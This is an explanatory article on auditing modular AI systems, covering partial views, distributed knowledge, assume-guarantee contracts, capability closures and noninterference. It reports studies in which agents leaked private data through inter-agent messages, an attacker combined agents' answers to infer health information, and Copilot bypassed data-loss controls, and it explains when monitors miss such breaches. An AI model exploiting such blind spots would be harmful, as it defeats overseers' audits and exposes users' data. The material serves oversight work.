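# Auditing modular AI systems when no component observes the full behaviour

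## Modules, partial views and safety verdicts

Many AI systems consist of several connected parts. One language model may read documents, another may write text, and an ordinary program may send the result. Auditing such a system means deciding, from the traces it leaves, whether it followed a rule. This is harder than auditing one program with one log, because each part receives and stores only a portion of what happens, and safety rules often concern how the portions combine. The theory dates from the 1980s, when computer scientists worked out what one processor in a network can infer from its own messages and what a group of processors can infer together. In the 1990s, control engineers took up the related problem of faults that no sensor registers directly.

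### The mail example

An office system might have three parts, a reader, a writer and a sender. The reader fetches a document and its label, which is either "confidential" or "ordinary". The writer receives the text without the label and turns it into a draft. The sender mails the draft and has access to an address book that separates colleagues from outsiders. The company's one rule is that no confidential document may reach an outsider. Detecting a breach therefore requires both the document's label and the recipient's status, but the reader has only the label, the sender has only the recipient's status, and the writer has neither.

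Each of the three is a *module*, a part of the system with its own inputs and outputs. A module can be a model, a tool, an agent (a model that chooses and carries out actions over several steps) or a component inside a neural network. The boundaries between modules depend on what the observer can access. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a content-moderation service. An outside auditor sees the service as a single component, while someone with internal access sees a model, filters, review queues and customisation layers.

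A *run*, written $w$, is one complete execution of the system, including events that nobody recorded. A *view*, written $v_i(w)$, is the part of run $w$ that observer $i$ sees. It is a function from runs to observations, so a given run always yields the same view, though different runs may yield identical views. The *pooled view* combines all the views of one run. A *system-wide property*, written $p(w)$, is a statement whose truth depends on the whole run. In the mail example, $p(w)$ is true when no confidential document reached an outsider in $w$.

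An *auditor* is a person, program or AI model that draws a verdict from a view. A *local verdict* is a conclusion about the system drawn from one view alone. Auditors mostly work from *records*, which are stored traces such as log entries, messages or receipts. A record can contain less information than the module had. For example, if the reader's log lists file names but omits the labels, an auditor working from that log sees less than the reader did.

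With one document and one recipient per run, the system has four possible runs.

| Run | Document (reader's view) | Recipient (sender's view) | Does $p$ hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | ordinary | colleague | yes |
| $w_2$ | ordinary | outsider | yes |
| $w_3$ | confidential | colleague | yes |
| $w_4$ | confidential | outsider | no |

### The indistinguishability test

A view settles $p$ only if all runs that look the same in that view have the same value of $p$. In symbols, for every pair of possible runs $w$ and $w'$:

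$$v_i(w) = v_i(w') \;\Rightarrow\; p(w) = p(w')$$

One pair of runs is enough to show that a view fails, if the view is the same in both runs and only one of them is a breach. For the reader, $w_3$ and $w_4$ are such a pair, because the document is confidential in both. For the sender, the pair is $w_2$ and $w_4$. The writer's view is the same in all four runs, so it fails too. The pooled view is different in every run, so it passes.

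A more capable auditor does not change these results. Any auditor who works from the reader's view alone receives the same input in $w_3$ and $w_4$, so a definite answer will be wrong in one of them. The auditor can still estimate the probability of a breach. If 5% of the recipients of confidential documents are outsiders, 5% is a reasonable estimate for a confidential document, but it does not establish which run took place.

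A view that is insufficient for the whole system may still be sufficient in particular runs. When the document is ordinary, every run compatible with the reader's view is safe, so the reader's view establishes $p$ in $w_1$ and $w_2$. The sender's view does the same in $w_1$ and $w_3$, where the recipient is a colleague. Neither view establishes anything in $w_4$, which is the only unsafe run, so neither module can ever detect a breach.

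Whether a view settles $p$ depends on which runs count as possible. Suppose the mail server blocks all outside addresses. Then $w_2$ and $w_4$ drop out of the table, and the reader's view settles $p$ trivially because every remaining run is safe. The auditor has added an assumption but no new record. If the block fails, $w_4$ was possible after all, and the verdict "safe" may be false even if the auditor read the log carefully.

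A module's view can reveal an event even when the module has no access to that event. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, compares small systems in which an error is always invisible to the observer. In one of them, the visible signal changes two steps after the error and never changes otherwise, so the observer can infer that the error happened. In another, the signal never changes, whether or not the error happens, so no observation can separate the two cases. The mail system would move from failure to success in the same way if the mail server returned a distinctive receipt to the reader after each outside delivery. The reader would still have no address book, but its view would differ between $w_3$ and $w_4$.

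### What one observer knows and what a group could know

The indistinguishability test comes from a definition of knowledge that Halpern and Moses (1990) developed for networks of processors in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. They treat a system as the set of its possible runs. At a given moment in a run, a processor *knows* a fact if the fact holds at every moment, in any possible run, when the processor has the same view. For finished runs, this means that observer $i$ knows $p$ in run $w$ if $p$ is true in every possible run $w'$ with $v_i(w') = v_i(w)$. Bollig adds a "knows whether" operator, which holds when the observer knows $p$ or knows that $p$ is false. A view passes the test exactly when, in every run, its observer knows whether $p$ holds.

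"Knows" is a technical term here and does not imply a mind. Halpern and Moses count a processor as knowing whatever follows from its view, even if nobody has worked it out. They also mention a stricter alternative, on which a processor knows only what its storage explicitly contains. The two definitions can give very different results in an audit, since a million log lines may entail a breach that nobody has yet derived from them.

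Halpern and Moses say that a group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know it. The group's joint view leaves open only the runs that every member's view leaves open. In $w_4$ the reader's view leaves open $w_3$ and $w_4$, and the sender's leaves open $w_2$ and $w_4$, so only $w_4$ remains. The reader and the sender therefore have distributed knowledge of a breach that neither knows about. Halpern and Moses also show that a group's distributed knowledge is the same as the knowledge of one imaginary observer who holds the joint view, so the joint view can be tested in the same way as any single view.

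Whatever one member knows is also distributed knowledge in the group, but $w_4$ shows that the converse fails. The distinction disappears when all processors base their knowledge on one shared memory, because then they all have the same view. When memories are separate, it takes work to turn distributed knowledge into knowledge that a particular observer has. Halpern and Moses call this *fact discovery*. Their example is detecting deadlock, a state in which each process waits for another and none can continue. Each process has information about its own waiting, and the circular wait can be detected only when some procedure collects this information. An audit of the mail system is also fact discovery.

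It is not always obvious which modules' records must be pooled. Suppose that in one run the reader fetches two documents, A (confidential) and B (ordinary), and the sender mails two drafts, one to an outsider and one to a colleague. The reader's and sender's records together now fail to settle $p$, because they do not show which draft came from which document. The writer's records show this, so they are needed to tell a breach from a safe run, even though the writer has no information about confidentiality or recipients.

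What a group can learn also depends on how its members share information. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) compares twelve definitions that differ in this respect. The main divide is between merging the members' raw information and exchanging only statements that the members know and can express in a given formal language. Merging always yields at least as much knowledge, and in some models more, because a member may be able to rule out a possibility that no sentence of the language describes. Audits have a cruder version of this problem. If the three modules in the two-document run submit summaries such as "one document was confidential", "each draft came from one document" and "one mail went outside", the summaries are all true but don't answer the question, although the underlying records would. Galimullin and Kuijer also stress that distributed knowledge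 is hypothetical, because the members could learn the fact by combining their information but may never do so.

### Where partial views arise

Agents that pass work to one another are the closest match to the mail example. For *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) built 1,000 simulated office tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task came with private data, typically 29 fields, of which the task required about three. A coordinating agent and a worker agent carried out the tasks, and the researchers checked the final output, the messages between the agents and the shared memory for fields the task did not require. In 2,076 of 4,979 runs, or 41.7%, the final output was clean but a message or the memory contained such a field. This is a share of all runs, although the paper describes it as the share of violations that an output-only audit misses. Some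 leak occurred in 68.9% of runs, so an auditor who saw only final outputs would have passed about 60% of the runs that contained one.

In that study, "leak" includes one agent giving another more information than the task needs, even if nothing leaves the system, and a company might reasonably tolerate some of that. The study also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rate of hidden leaks varied from 24.8% of runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 59.6% for GPT-4o, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. The comparison between views does carry over. In this set-up, the choice of channel mattered far more than the number of channels. The messages alone showed a leak in 68.8% of runs, almost all of the 68.9% that leaked, and adding the memory to the output and the messages exposed no further leaking runs.

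The private fields in *AgentLeak* were each sensitive by themselves. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) studied agents that each held a harmless table, such as customer names, purchases or insurance claims. An attacker could infer someone's health concerns only by combining the agents' answers, so an audit that checked each answer separately would find nothing wrong.

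A commercial product had a related fault in early 2026. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reported that Microsoft's Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails even though the emails were labelled and company rules against data loss were in place. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's service advisory, which attributed the fault to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. An administrator who inspected only the labels and the rules would have found both in order. Neither report establishes that a message reached an outsider, so the case parallels the mismatch between label and action in the mail example, but not the breach.

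The same structure can occur inside one neural network. A researcher may train a probe, a small classifier that reads one feature from the numerical activity of one layer, to detect whether a document is confidential. Activity elsewhere in the network may encode the recipient's status. Each probe's output is a view as defined above. Someone with full access to the network can record all of its activity, so the pooled view is available, as it seldom is for an office system, but it is difficult to interpret. A component's position does not determine whether its view is enough to identify a breach. Later layers compute from earlier ones and may already combine the document's confidentiality with the recipient's status.

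Access is the main obstacle when different firms run the services. One company may supply the model behind a customer-service chatbot, a second may host it, and a third may add filters and its own documents. Neumann and Singh observe that each party in such a supply chain can generally see and control only what it manages itself, and that typically nobody observes all the components and their interactions. The records needed to settle $p$ may all exist without anyone being able to examine them together.

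### Settling, agreeing and being right

It is easy to confuse three questions about a modular AI system: whether any one module's partial view is enough to show whether the system is safe, whether the verdicts based on these partial views agree, and whether those verdicts are correct.

Whether any local view can settle the matter depends on the views and the set of possible runs, and is fixed before any auditor gives a verdict. In the mail example, none can. Engineers who want to catch faults as they occur require less than a view that settles everything. A fault is *diagnosable* if an observer with the pooled view can always detect it within a bounded delay. It is *codiagnosable* if, whenever it occurs, at least one local observer can detect it within a bounded delay from its own view. Which observer detects it can vary between runs.

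Whether the verdicts agree depends on the rule each auditor follows. Suppose one auditor has the reader's view, another has the sender's, and both report "safe" unless they see a breach. Neither ever sees one, so they agree in all four runs and are wrong in $w_4$. If, with the same system and views, each auditor instead raises an alarm whenever its own half of a breach is present, they disagree in $w_2$ and $w_3$, where one of them raises a false alarm, and agree in $w_1$ and $w_4$, where both are right.

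A more careful rule adds a third verdict, *unknown*, for when an auditor's records fit both a safe and an unsafe run. Under this rule neither auditor makes an error, and in $w_4$ both report "unknown". Since $w_4$ is the only run that produces two unknowns, a supervisor who receives both verdicts and has the table of possible runs can deduce the breach. A supervisor who treats "unknown" as "no problem found" repeats the error made under the first rule.

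A verdict is correct if it matches what happened in the run, but parts of the run may have left no record, so counting how often auditors agree does not measure how often they are correct. Suppose one run in a hundred contains a breach, and two auditors both report "safe" unless they see one. If neither sees the breach, they will agree on all 100 runs and be wrong about one, and their agreement on that run will look the same as on the others.

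## When separate checks on each module are enough

Separate checks on each module can establish a property of the whole system that can't be established from any single view. Auditors must state what each module needs from the others and confirm that the others provide it. Computer scientists call this method *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Unlike reading a log after the event, it limits what each module can do in any run, so unsafe runs can't happen if the limits hold.

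### The assume-guarantee rule

Few modules behave well whatever they receive. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, give the example of a circuit whose output may leave its intended range if an input line carries half the proper voltage. They therefore describe a module by a pair of conditions. The *assumption* concerns what the module receives from its surroundings, and the *guarantee* concerns what the module does as long as the assumption holds. The notation $\langle A \rangle\, M\, \langle G \rangle$ means that module $M$ guarantees $G$ whenever $A$ holds. For two modules working together, written $M_1 \parallel M_2$, the basic rule is

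$$\frac{\langle A \rangle\, M_1\, \langle G \rangle \qquad \langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_2\, \langle A \rangle}{\langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle G \rangle}$$

If $M_1$ guarantees $G$ whenever $A$ holds, and $M_2$ guarantees $A$ unconditionally, then the two together guarantee $G$.

The proof in Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, is short. A run of the combined system is a run that both modules permit. $A$ holds in the run because $M_2$ permits it. $G$ then holds because $M_1$ permits the run and $A$ holds in it. The same argument works for a chain of modules in which each guarantee serves as the next module's assumption. Ten modules with ten internal states each can have ten billion combined states, and the rule replaces a search through all of them with ten separate checks.

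If a system satisfies $G$, the rule can always prove it with some assumption $A$. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) shows this by taking $A$ to be the full behaviour of $M_2$. This saves no work, since checking $M_1$ against that assumption amounts to checking the whole system. The hard part in practice is finding an assumption that is simple enough to check and strong enough to prove $G$.

### Modules that depend on each other

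In the basic rule the dependence runs one way. Often it runs both ways, so that $M_1$ guarantees $G_1$ assuming $G_2$, and $M_2$ guarantees $G_2$ assuming $G_1$. It does not always follow that the two modules together guarantee both $G_1$ and $G_2$.

Abadi and Lamport demonstrate the problem with two processes, one controlling a variable $c$ and the other a variable $d$. Both variables start at 0, and each process repeatedly copies the other's value. If $d$ is always 0 then $c$ is always 0, and vice versa. The circular inference from this, that both variables are always 0, is correct. But it is also true that if $d$ eventually becomes 1, so does $c$, and vice versa. The same kind of inference then concludes that both variables eventually become 1, which is false because they stay at 0.

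The difference is that "always 0" can fail only at a definite moment. One process would have to break its guarantee first, while its assumption still held, and its own specification forbids that. "Eventually 1" has no such moment, so both processes can wait forever without either failing first. Properties like "always 0", which can fail only at a definite moment, are *safety properties* in the technical sense, and properties like "eventually 1", which require something to happen eventually, are *liveness properties*. For safety properties, Abadi and Lamport make the circular argument valid by requiring each guarantee to last one step longer than its assumption. If the assumption has held for the first $n$ steps, the guarantee must hold for the first $n+1$. Both guarantees then hold at the first step, therefore at the second, and so on.

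An audit may need to check both safety properties, such as "no confidential document reaches an outsider", and liveness properties, such as "every breach eventually raises an alarm". Two monitoring programs that each raise an alarm once the other has done so would both meet their specifications even if neither ever raised one. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses circular contracts, in which each learning agent relies on all the others to meet their obligations, and restricts those obligations to safety formulas.

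Maier proves in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that circular rules cannot both avoid every false conclusion and reach every true one. But by adding auxiliary assertions, Namjoshi and Trefler obtain a circular rule that does both, so the two results must concern different classes of rule. They also show how to turn a circular proof into a non-circular one, so modules can depend on each other without the proof being circular.

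### A missing link in the mail example

In the original mail system, the label never leaves the reader, so the sender cannot act on it. Suppose the company redesigns the system so that the reader attaches the label to the text and the sender blocks any labelled draft addressed to an outsider. Three contracts must hold for the company's rule $p$ to follow.

| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
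| Reader | none | the text of every confidential document carries the label |
| Writer | the text of every confidential document carries the label | every draft of a confidential document carries the label |
| Sender | every draft of a confidential document carries the label | no confidential document reaches an outsider |

Engineers test the reader on a thousand documents, and it labels every confidential one. They test the sender on labelled drafts, and it blocks all those addressed to outsiders. Nobody tests whether the writer keeps labels, because the company thinks of it as a drafting tool. The writer returns plain text without the label, so when a confidential document is addressed to an outsider, the sender receives an unlabelled draft and mails it. The reader and the sender have both met their contracts, since the sender's contract doesn't cover confidential drafts that arrive without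 a label.

The sender's log does not show the fault, because an unlabelled draft looks the same whether the document was ordinary or the writer removed a label. Someone has to check the sender's assumption at the writer, by comparing the label on the incoming text with the label on the outgoing draft.

The sender's contract requires slightly more than the sender needs. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) defines a module's *weakest assumption* as the condition that its surroundings satisfy exactly when the property holds. For the sender, the weakest assumption is that confidential drafts addressed to outsiders carry the label, while drafts for colleagues may omit it. But the writer has no access to the recipients, so it can meet even this weaker condition only by labelling every confidential draft.

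A contract covers every run that a module can produce, whereas the engineers' thousand documents are only a sample. This matters most for the writer if it is a language model, because nobody can prove that the model will always copy a label. A safer design would have a small ordinary program copy the label from the incoming text to the draft. If a draft draws on several documents, the program adds the label if any of them is confidential. An engineer can prove that the program does this whatever the model writes, provided that no draft can bypass it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) follows a similar strategy for AI agents, proving guarantees for reference executions and using isolation to extend them to arbitrary agents. Engineers can reuse a module's proof in a new system, but they must check again that the modules are compatible, because compatibility depends on the combination.

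Other researchers apply contracts while an agent is running. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) monitors an agent's tool calls, using the example of an agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and it requires the agent to stay within the authorised limit. If the service supplies a limit that is too high, the agent can overpay customers and still meet its contract. Judging the company's losses would therefore require a second contract, for the policy service, as well as the agent's.

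These methods are for particular designs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no general framework for verifying arbitrary arrangements of agents part by part. It lists contracts for agents with non-deterministic outputs as an open challenge.

### Capabilities that are dangerous only together

A simpler check tests whether each agent alone can reach a forbidden result. Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents can both pass this check and still reach the forbidden result together.

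Spera describes a system by its *capabilities* (things it can do, such as searching for flights) and the rules that connect them. A rule $(S, T)$ *fires* when the system has every capability in the set $S$, and it then gives the system every capability in the set $T$. The system never loses a capability. A collection of such rules is a *directed hypergraph*, which, unlike an ordinary graph, allows one arrow to start from several points at once. The *closure* of a starting set $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, contains every capability the system can reach from $A$ by firing rules repeatedly. The set $A$ is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

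The algorithm for computing the closure keeps a counter for each rule:

1. For each capability, list the rules that require it.
2. Set each rule's counter to its number of prerequisites.
3. Put the starting capabilities on a worklist and mark them as reached.
4. Take a capability off the worklist and subtract one from the counter of every rule that requires it.
5. When a counter falls to zero, fire the rule. Mark any new capabilities as reached and add them to the worklist.
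6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the worklist is empty, then look for forbidden capabilities among those reached.

With $n$ capabilities, $m$ rules and at most $k$ prerequisites per rule, this takes time of order $n + mk$, so it is fast even for large systems.

Spera illustrates the closure with a travel assistant that starts with two capabilities, understanding a request and retrieving the user's profile. Understanding the request makes flight search, hotel search and visa checks available. The two searches and the profile together allow price optimisation. Price optimisation then allows hotel booking and, combined with the visa check, flight booking. After five rounds the assistant has all twelve capabilities in the example. An agent that started with only the ability to understand requests would gain just the two searches and the visa check, and one that started with only the profile would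 gain no new capabilities.

The proof that safety can fail in combination needs only three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, where $f$ is forbidden, and one rule, $(\{u_1, u_2\}, \{f\})$. In the mail system, $u_1$ could be reading confidential documents, $u_2$ mailing outsiders, and $f$ sending a confidential document to an outsider. An agent with only $u_1$ is safe, and so is an agent with only $u_2$, because in each case the rule's counter falls from 2 to 1 and stops there. If the two agents work together, the counter reaches 0 and the system gains $f$.

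An ordinary graph, in which each arrow runs from one capability to another, cannot represent a case where $u_1$ and $u_2$ lead to $f$ only together. An arrow from $u$ to $v$ means that $u$ alone is enough for $v$, so the graph can have no path to $f$ from either $u_1$ or $u_2$. Every path starts from a single capability, so having both adds no new path. Spera grants that one could add an artificial point to stand for the pair, but that point would not be a capability of the system. If every rule has a single prerequisite, however, the closure of a combined set is the union of the two separate closures, so agents that are safe alone are safe together.

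Testing agents in pairs can miss unsafe combinations of three or more. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ together give $c$, and that $c$ and $d$ together give the unsafe capability $f$. Each rule has only two prerequisites, and any two of $a$, $b$ and $d$ are safe, but all three together lead to $f$. The reliable procedure is to pool the agents' capabilities and compute the closure of the combined set.

Spera concludes that validating components individually and then combining them gives no formal guarantee of safety. This is true if validation means testing each component alone. It does not refute assume-guarantee reasoning, which would treat the agent with $u_1$ as safe provided that nothing else in the system supplies $u_2$. The agent with $u_2$ violates that condition, so the reasoning does not establish that the pair is safe.

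### The audit surface and its cost

Spera also proposes a *safe audit surface*, a report on what a system can do now and what it could acquire. For a safe starting set $A$, the report has three parts:

- the permitted capabilities that $A$ already reaches, but only through rules with joint prerequisites;
- the *near-miss frontier*, which contains each capability that is the only one missing from some rule and that the system can add safely;
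- a ranking of possible additions by the number of permitted capabilities that each would make available.

The computation takes on the order of $|V|(n + mk)$ steps, where $|V|$ is the number of capabilities, because the ranking requires a closure for each candidate. Spera notes that an approximation may be necessary for systems with thousands of capabilities. An auditor can verify an entry in the first part by replaying the rules that produced it, without having to trust the whole report.

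The claims for this report go further than the proofs support. It can omit safe additions, although Spera says it is complete because every safe addition belongs to the near-miss frontier. Suppose a permitted capability requires $x$ and $y$, no other rule uses them, and the system has neither. Adding $x$ is safe, but $x$ is not in the frontier because the system lacks both of the rule's prerequisites. More seriously, the ranking leaves forbidden capabilities out of the count but, as defined, does not exclude additions that unlock them. In the three-capability example, the only candidate for an agent with $u_1$ is $u_2$. Anyone using the ranking would have to test each entry for safety separately.

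Spera also claims that adding the best-ranked capability at each step gives a result close to the best possible. This claim depends on diminishing returns: a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. The same example violates that condition, since $u_1$ and $u_2$ add one capability each alone but three together.

Spera's claim that recognising a *minimal unsafe set* is coNP-complete, which would make it intractable under standard assumptions, is also doubtful. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one of its members is removed. One closure shows whether a set is unsafe, and one more for each member shows whether removing that member makes it safe, so a set of ten capabilities takes eleven closures. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can still take a great deal of computation, because there may be so many of them. If a forbidden result needs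 twenty steps and either of two tools can supply each step, there are more than a million. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) repeats the hardness claim. It also shows that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a database query language built from if-then rules, and uses the equivalence to update the audit surface after a change without recomputing all of it.

### How common joint prerequisites are

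To find out how often real tasks have joint prerequisites, Spera examined 900 tool-use trajectories from two public benchmarks, 500 from ToolBench and 400 from TaskBench. Overall, 42.6% contained at least one joint prerequisite, with a 95% confidence interval of 39.4% to 45.8%. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

This figure counts joint prerequisites, which need not be dangerous. For example, a travel assistant may need both a price and a visa check before it books a flight. The data suggest that a model with only single-prerequisite arrows would misdescribe many real tasks, but they do not show how often agents that are safe alone become unsafe together. Spera inferred the ToolBench dependencies with an automated rule. Two annotators labelled a tenth of the sample by hand and agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the same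 team processed both datasets, and planned replications on two further benchmarks had no results when the paper appeared.

Spera concedes that the underlying mathematics is old. Logicians knew the effect from if-then rules in the 1970s, and security researchers have long studied attackers who combine several permissions to gain one that nobody granted them. Spera's contribution is applying the mathematics to AI agents. Spera works at a company, Minerva CQ, and states that a provisional patent covers the paper's methods. Spera therefore has a commercial interest in the framework, though readers can check the three-capability proof themselves.

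The main practical limit is that someone must know the rules beforehand. The closure includes every consequence of the rules it is given, but misses any that depend on a rule the engineers left out. In the study by Patil and colleagues, an attacker inferred a person's health concerns from harmless tables held by different agents. A closure would have flagged this only if the engineers had already listed the inference as a rule. The closure also shows only what a system could do, so auditors still need the records to tell whether a breach occurred in a particular run.

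### Why secrecy is harder to combine

The company's rule is a property of single runs, because an auditor with the full record of a run can decide whether a confidential document reached an outsider in it. But information can leak even when every run follows the rule. Suppose the sender never mails a confidential draft to an outsider but holds up all other mail while it processes one. An outsider who notices the delay can infer that the company is handling something confidential. An auditor can detect this leak only by comparing runs that involve a confidential document with runs that do not.

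Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, make this distinction precise. A *trace property* is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all of its runs are in the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable systems, where each system is represented by the set of all its runs. One example is *generalised noninterference*, a definition of secrecy for systems whose inputs do not fully determine their outputs. Let $H(t)$ be the secret inputs in run $t$, and $L(t)$ the events that a member of the public can observe. A system with the set of runs $T$ satisfies the definition if

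$$\forall t_1, t_2 \in T\;\; \exists t_3 \in T:\quad H(t_3) = H(t_1) \;\text{ and }\; L(t_3) = L(t_2)$$

Every public observation must be compatible with every possible sequence of secret inputs, so someone who sees only the public view cannot rule out any sequence.

Separate checks can fail for a property that requires certain runs to exist, because connecting two modules removes every run that they do not both permit. If all runs of a module satisfy a trace property, removing some of them cannot make the property false. Secrecy, however, may depend on the runs that were removed. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, with nothing fixing which. Someone who sees a 1 cannot tell whether it is the secret. A version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing that the original could not do, but it reveals the secret every time.

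*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) was an early treatment of this problem. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives a worked example. System A receives and sends any number of secret messages. At some point it sends a public "stop" signal, then publicly reports whether the number of secret messages before the signal was odd or even. By itself, A reveals nothing about its secret inputs, because although an extra secret input would change the count from odd to even, A could also have sent an extra secret output, which would change it back. System B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it.

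When the two are connected, each one's secret outputs become the other's secret inputs, and A's stop signal goes to B. Every message between them adds one to both counts. If they exchange three messages and A also receives one secret message from outside, A counts four and reports "even", while B counts three and reports "odd". Without outside input the reports would always match, so a member of the public who sees a mismatch knows that a secret message arrived from outside. An extra output from A can no longer hide that message, because the output also raises B's count.

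Separate checks become sufficient again if each module meets a stricter condition. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, calls this condition *restrictiveness* and proves that connecting restrictive systems produces a restrictive system. As Brackin and colleagues define it, a restrictive module can accept any input at any time, and a secret input must not change the part of its state that affects public behaviour. If two of the module's states differ only in secret information, its responses to the same public input must also look the same to the public in both states. System B fails this test because a secret message just before the stop signal changes what it later reports. However, the stricter condition also rejects some modules, such as B, that are harmless alone.

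Another option is to define secrecy without "there exists". *Hypercontracts* (2021) extends assume-guarantee contracts to hyperproperties and applies them to a form of noninterference in which unauthorised users must see the same output in any two runs with the same public input. Removing runs cannot violate this condition, and an auditor needs exactly two runs to show a violation. The condition suits a deterministic program better than a language model that samples its words, because the model can give different answers to the same public input without revealing a secret.

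Even when a combination is secure, the separate results may be too coarse to prove it. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) considers a program part that satisfies generalised noninterference, followed by one that satisfies the stricter form. Together they satisfy generalised noninterference, but the logic's core rules cannot derive this from the two results alone. The result for the later part requires a public variable to have the same value in all runs, while the result for the earlier part guarantees only that a suitable third run exists. A more detailed description of each part makes a proof possible.

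Whether separate checks are enough also depends on the direction in which messages flow. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, prove that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback, and they give a method of connecting systems that preserves it when there is feedback. Systems A and B send messages both ways, whereas the mail system passes text one way, from reader to writer to sender. Returning a delivery receipt to the reader would help an auditor detect a breach, but it would also introduce feedback, so the engineers would have to check secrecy again for the whole system.

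## How much information the modules must share

When separate checks cannot establish a property, someone has to combine information from several modules. The simplest way is to send every log to one place, but logs can be large, and their owners may not want to share them. How much the modules must share depends on what the auditor wants to find out and how much each module's view reveals on its own.

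### The limit on one view

The indistinguishability test has only two outcomes: a view settles $p$ or it does not. A view that fails may still be useful if safe and unsafe runs usually look different in it. To measure how different they look, let $P$ be the distribution of a module's view in safe runs and $Q$ its distribution in unsafe runs. The *total variation distance* between them, as Hunter, Milojević and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions*, define it, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set $S$ of observations. When the number of possible observations is finite, it equals half the sum of the gaps for single observations:

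$$d(P,Q) = \max_S |Q(S) - P(S)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_o |Q(o) - P(o)|$$

A detector raises an alarm for some set $S$ of observations. Its true-positive rate, the share of unsafe runs in which it raises an alarm, is $Q(S)$. Its false-positive rate, the share of safe runs in which it does so, is $P(S)$. Therefore

$$\text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate} = Q(S) - P(S) \le d(P,Q)$$

A randomised detector is a mixture of deterministic ones, so it has the same limit. A detector reaches this limit if it raises an alarm for exactly those observations that are more probable in unsafe runs than in safe ones.

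In the mail example, suppose that 20% of documents are confidential and 5% of recipients are outsiders, independently of each other. In 100 typical runs, an ordinary document goes to a colleague 76 times and to an outsider 4 times. A confidential document goes to a colleague 19 times and to an outsider once, which is a breach. The reader's view is "confidential" in the unsafe run and in 19 of the 99 safe runs, so its distance is $1 - 19/99$, or about 0.81. The sender's view is "outsider" in the unsafe run and in 4 of the 99 safe runs, so its distance is about 0.96.

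Both distances are large, but neither module can establish that a breach has happened. If the reader module raises an alarm for every confidential document, it catches every breach, but 19 of its 20 alarms are false. The distance compares rates within safe runs to rates within unsafe runs, so it doesn't reflect how rare unsafe runs are.

At a distance of 0, every detector raises alarms equally often in safe and unsafe runs, so none is better than chance. At a distance of 1, no observation occurs in both kinds of run (ignoring events of probability zero), so the view determines $p$. Between these extremes, an auditor seldom knows the exact distance, because nobody knows how faults that have not yet occurred will look. Testing a detector can only put a lower bound on the distance. If its alarm rates in safe and unsafe runs differ by 0.6, the distance is at least 0.6, allowing for sampling error.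 A detector may fail because the view is uninformative or because the detector is poor.

### Two views that are worthless alone

In some systems the distance for each individual view is 0. Suppose two services each load version 0 or version 1 of an access policy, and a run is unsafe only when the versions differ. Each service picks its version by an independent toss of a fair coin, so the four possible runs are equally likely.

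| First service | Second service | Safe? | Alarms, if each service raises one on version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | none |
| 0 | 1 | no | one |
| 1 | 0 | no | one |
| 1 | 1 | yes | two |

Each service has version 1 in half of the safe runs and half of the unsafe runs, so neither version alone helps distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. In the pooled view, the distance between safe and unsafe runs is 1, because the versions match in every safe run and differ in every unsafe one. If one service sends its single bit to the other, the receiving service can determine whether the run is safe. Exchanging only risk estimates doesn't help, because both estimates are one half.

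All the information is in the relation between the two bits. If the views had been independent of each other among safe runs, and also among unsafe runs, pooling them would not have helped. The pooled distribution would be the product of the separate ones, so two views that each have distance 0 would still have distance 0 together.

The example also depends on an exact balance. If the second service loads version 0 in 90% of runs, the first service has version 1 in 90% of unsafe runs but only 10% of safe runs, so its distance rises from 0 to 0.8. The second service's version still gives no information about whether a run is unsafe, because the first service chooses its version with a fair coin. Few real systems are likely to be balanced this exactly, but the example shows that a fault doesn't always leave a trace in a single view.

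The same construction works for $k$ modules if each has an independent fair bit and a run is unsafe when the number of 1s is odd. For any values of $k-1$ of the bits, one value of the remaining bit makes the run safe and the other makes it unsafe, and both are equally likely. Each pattern of $k-1$ bits therefore has probability $2^{-(k-1)}$ in both safe and unsafe runs. With ten modules, there are 1,023 ways to choose a group of one or more, and for 1,022 of those groups, the members' combined bits give no information about whether a run is safe.

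However, a verdict can depend on every module without requiring much communication. The first module can send its bit to the second, which sends the third a single bit indicating whether the sum of their two bits is odd, and so on. Ten modules need only nine one-bit messages.

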